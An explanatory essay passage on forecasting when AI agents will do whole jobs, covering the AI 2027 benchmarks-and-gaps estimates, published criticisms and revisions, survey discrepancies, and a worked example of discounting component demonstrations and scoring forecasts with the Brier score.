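| Time horizon | Finish month-long projects 80% of the time | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work on very large programs | 3 | 3 | 11 |
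| Feedback | Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several programs that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | Do the projects AI companies actually work on | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Reach the required numbers and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Anything missing from the list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Total | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

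The median of each total would be somewhat higher than the sum, because the estimates have long upper tails. Lifland's range for the feedback gap, for example, runs from 0.8 to 45 months.

The forecasters could add the gaps between milestones because they defined each milestone as harder than the one before and estimated only the extra time needed to reach it. This is like multiplying the probabilities of successive steps, each conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. If the estimates are right, the total must be right, but each estimate is a guess about an agent that nobody has built.

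Some of the guesses were based on data. For the feedback gap, Jurkovic compared tidy tasks with messier ones that gave less feedback. Among tasks longer than an hour, the best success rate on messy tasks in December 2024 was lower than the rate an earlier model had reached on tidy tasks seven months before. On shorter tasks the delay was 15 months. FutureSearch noted that agents on RE-Bench checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about three times for human experts. An agent that depends so heavily on a score may do much worse on a project without one.

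The two groups disagreed mainly about the size of the discount. According to *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch's forecasters roughly agreed with the others about when an agent would solve RE-Bench. But their gaps add up to more than twice Jurkovic's.

Lifland and Jurkovic also used a simpler method, extending METR's time-horizon trend until it reached the level a superhuman coder would need. Lifland thought that level was about six months on real work, but he set it at ten years on METR's tasks because those tasks are easier than real work of the same length. The longer horizon is 20 times the shorter one, or 4.3 more doublings, which adds about 19 months to the forecast at the 4.5 months per doubling he assumed.

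### Criticisms and replies

The most detailed criticism came from a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One target was the assumption, to which the forecasters gave a 40–45% probability, that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take

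4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2029, even if it starts at one nanosecond. This matters less for benchmarks-and-gaps, which uses the curve over a shorter range.

Another criticism was that Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but their simulation used dates that the forecasters chose themselves. The curve also depended on a guess that scores would level off at about 2.0. If they levelled off at 1.4, agents would never reach 1.5. For the gaps, titotal saw no good way to validate guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

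Other assumptions in a model can also offset a large allowance for integration. Lifland's gaps add up to three and a half years, but he assumed that AI would speed up AI research along the way. When titotal removed that assumption, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was four years later.

*Comments on AI 2027* objects more broadly that people are bad at guessing which skills a job requires, so they discover more gaps after closing the ones they listed. A reply acknowledged that people had made this mistake about chess, but said it had generally been clearer that solving earlier benchmarks would fall far short of superhuman coding. The "other" row partly addresses the objection by allowing for unknown gaps. It would have allowed for the skill that Wang's kitchen robot lacked, which nobody had listed.

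Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed to fix several mistakes and paid titotal $500. They still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility, and challenged critics to produce a better forecast. They first wrote that the criticisms would not change their overall median much, then added that the resulting changes might.

### How the forecast has moved

The table shows the forecast's main revisions, which do not all use the same milestone. An *automated coder* is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A *superhuman AI researcher* is the equivalent for research as a whole. It comes later than a superhuman coder in the *AI 2027* scenario.

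| Published | Forecast | Milestone | Median or expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland, benchmarks-and-gaps | Superhuman coder | December 2028 |
| May 2025 | Lifland, revised version | Superhuman coder | March 2030 |
| December 2025 | New model | Superhuman coder | About 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

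The new model, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), has no list of gaps. Its users choose the time horizon that full coding automation would require, so one number now contains most of the allowance for integration. The new model's date was up to five years later than the date from the simpler of the two 2025 methods. About two of those years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could automate coding.

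Replacing seven guesses with one did not make the forecast less fragile. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters, and that changing the one that determines whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

By early 2026 the forecasters could check part of their *AI 2027* scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. Meanwhile, their expected dates were moving earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

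In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a measure closer to the finished job, the amount by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. For the simplest version of this method, the AI Futures Project lists Kokotajlo's estimates as a twofold speed-up now, a twentyfold speed-up for an automated coder, and five months for the speed-up's excess over 1 to double. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder around May 2028. This method needs no guess about how benchmark tasks differ from real work, but it relies partly on employees' reports of their own productivity.

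The largest revision came in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI, and infer from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They now put the speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

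Outsiders can't check much of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

If the November forecast is right, the original discount was too large. Lifland had added more than a year to his model's date of December 2028, partly to allow for the model's unknown flaws. In December 2025 and August 2026 he thought the adjusted date was more accurate, but by November even December 2028 looked too late. Nobody can score the forecast properly until a superhuman coder arrives or the dates pass.

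### Every task in 2047, every occupation in 2116

Forecasts from a 2023 survey of AI researchers seem to include far more time for integration. According to the AI Futures Project, the median date was 2047 for unaided machines that can do any task better than people, and 2116, 69 years later, for machines that can take over every occupation completely.

Taken literally, the questions imply little such lag. If machines outperform people at every possible task, including coordinating other tasks, they should be able to do every occupation. Slow adoption can't explain the difference either, because an occupation counts as automatable once machines could do it, whether or not employers use them.

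The researchers may have pictured isolated tasks in one case and whole jobs in the other. If so, the 69 years partly reflect their intuitive discount for integration. But driverless cars took 13 years to go from the Urban Challenge to public rides, less than a fifth as long, even though they needed new hardware and had to be safe among pedestrians.

Question framing probably explains much of the 69-year gap. The survey's answers also changed greatly depending on whether it asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year in which the milestone would reach a given probability, even though the event was the same. A forecaster therefore shouldn't use 69 years as an estimate of integration lag. A better survey would ask the same people, in the same format, about one job and a list of its parts.

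A newer survey asked for forecasts that people can already check, though not about whole occupations. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 88% for SWE-bench Verified, while the actual score was 81%. Forecasters underestimated the score on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. They also predicted only about half of the leading AI companies' revenue, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo. Revenue is a rough measure of practical use, and the revenue forecast was already too low, so discounting it further would have made it worse.

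### Choosing the discount

The discount depends on whether the forecast is of a ranking, a success rate or a date. For a ranking, forecasters usually lower their confidence in the order of closely matched systems rather than lowering every system's score. For a success rate, the discount depends on the number of steps, how failures cluster and whether the agent can repair them. For a date, the forecaster needs to estimate the delay between the component demonstrations and a working agent.

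The next step is to list what the component test left out. For software, the gaps in the *AI 2027* work are a good start. For a robot, the list should also include awkward starting positions, a shared battery and the handover between skills. Each item should have a range, and the last should cover things nobody has thought of. A forecaster who has already raised the required standard to allow for a gap, as Lifland did with the ten-year horizon, shouldn't also add months for it.

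Past projects can then suggest how long the work will take. The most useful ones resemble the new project in these respects:

- **Physical or digital setting.** One better model can improve every step of a digital job at once, while a robot may also need new hands.
- **Cost of a trial.** Developers who can run a thousand attempts overnight will find faults sooner than those who get one launch a year.
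- **Ease of recovery.** A program can often undo a mistake, but a car can't undo a collision.
- **Human help.** The 18-month lag in the DARPA Robotics Challenge is a guide only to robots that will also have operators.

The comparison must include projects that have not succeeded, or the forecaster will expect the agent too soon. Suppose three projects in a group succeeded after one, two and three years, while two others remain unfinished after six. The successful ones took two years on average. But the five projects have used 18 project-years to produce three successes, or one for every six project-years. If the chance of success is the same each year, the median wait is about 4.2 years.

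An end-to-end test should change the estimate much more than another component demonstration, because agents that can't do the whole job often have working parts. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent can already do a job. If a demonstration of its parts would succeed for 95% of agents that can do the job and 70% of those that can't, a success raises the estimate only to 25%. If 90% of capable agents and 10% of the others would pass a full test, a pass raises the original 20% to 69% and a failure lowers it to 3%.

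### A worked example

Suppose that on December 5, 2026, a company separately demonstrates every skill an agent needs to do a small firm's monthly accounts. A forecaster wants to estimate the probability that, by December 5, 2028, an agent will do the whole job unaided for at least 95 of 100 test firms. All the inputs here are illustrative.

The job is digital and practice runs are cheap, so the forecaster gives 70% weight to a group of projects with a median lag of 1.5 years. The other 30% goes to a slower group with a median lag of 12 years, because some payments are hard to reverse and serious errors may not show up until an audit.

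The simplest assumption is an exponential waiting time, which means that the chance of success in the next month stays the same however long the project has run. If the median wait is *m* years, the chance of success within *t* years is

1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*).

For two years, this gives 60% for the fast group and 11% for the slow one. The combined chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 11%, or about 45%. The table shows how the combined chance changes with the weights.

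| Weight on the fast group | Chance within two years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55% | 1.7 years |
| 70% | 45% | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 36% | 3.6 years |
| 30% | 26% | 6.4 years |
| 10% | 16% | 10.2 years |

Moving ten points of weight changes the two-year chance by about five points. The median wait is much more sensitive, especially when the slow group has most of the weight. Two forecasters who disagree about the weights may therefore give similar probabilities for 2028 but median dates several years apart.

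If the medians describe only successful projects, and one project in five never succeeds, the 45% falls to 36%. The exponential assumption also gives the fast group a 21% chance of success in the first six months. If no similar project has ever finished that quickly, the forecaster should add a minimum delay.

A lack of success by December 2028 would also be evidence. The weight on the fast group should then fall from 70% to 51%, because a fast project would probably have succeeded by that date. The chance of success in the following two years would be 36%, lower than the original 45%.

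The weights represent uncertainty about which group the project resembles. They don't suit a project that definitely needs both a quick software part and a slow mechanical one, because the whole machine has to wait for the later part. In that case, the forecast date should come from the slow group.

### Why a fixed percentage fails

The right cut to a forecast based on components depends on the deadline, so cutting every forecast by half would be simpler but less accurate. In the worked example, the slow group has an 11% chance of success within two years and a 50% chance within 12. Someone who started from near-certainty would need to cut the two-year forecast by 89% and the 12-year forecast by half. For the fast group, the 12-year chance is over 99%, so that forecast needs hardly any cut.

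A fixed cut also fails for success rates, because errors lower the success rate of a 20-step job far more than that of a two-step job. For the long office chains that Wan and colleagues tested, the product of the separate success rates was already too low, so cutting it would have made the forecast worse. Lowering every score by the same percentage doesn't change the rankings.

### Scoring the method

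A forecast can be scored later only if the forecaster writes down the job, the standard, the deadline, how much human help is allowed and who will judge the result. The forecaster should also record the undiscounted probability so that readers can tell whether the discount improved the forecast.

The *Brier score*, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. If events given a 45% chance happen 45% of the time, the average score is 0.248. An undiscounted forecast of 90% on the same events would average 0.45. But someone who always said 50% would average 0.25, so forecasts near 50% are weak evidence of skill.

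A better test includes jobs for which the method gives very different answers. Suppose half the jobs belong to the fast group and half to the slow one, and the two-year chances of 60% and 11% are correct. Forecasting those chances would give an average Brier score of about 0.17. Giving every job the same 35.5% would average 0.23, even though it predicts the right total number of successes.

Such a test takes many forecasts, because even out of 20 events that each have a 45% chance, anywhere from five to 13 successes would be unsurprising. Forecasters can learn something sooner by checking intermediate predictions, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did, but their results varied greatly with the scoring rules. They put progress at 58–66% of the predicted pace when they averaged by category, and at 75% or 84% when they averaged individual predictions. Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times as fast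 as in a typical run of their 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve they had published, which contained an error. Forecasters should therefore publish the exact curve and the averaging rule with the forecast, before they know which version will make it look better.
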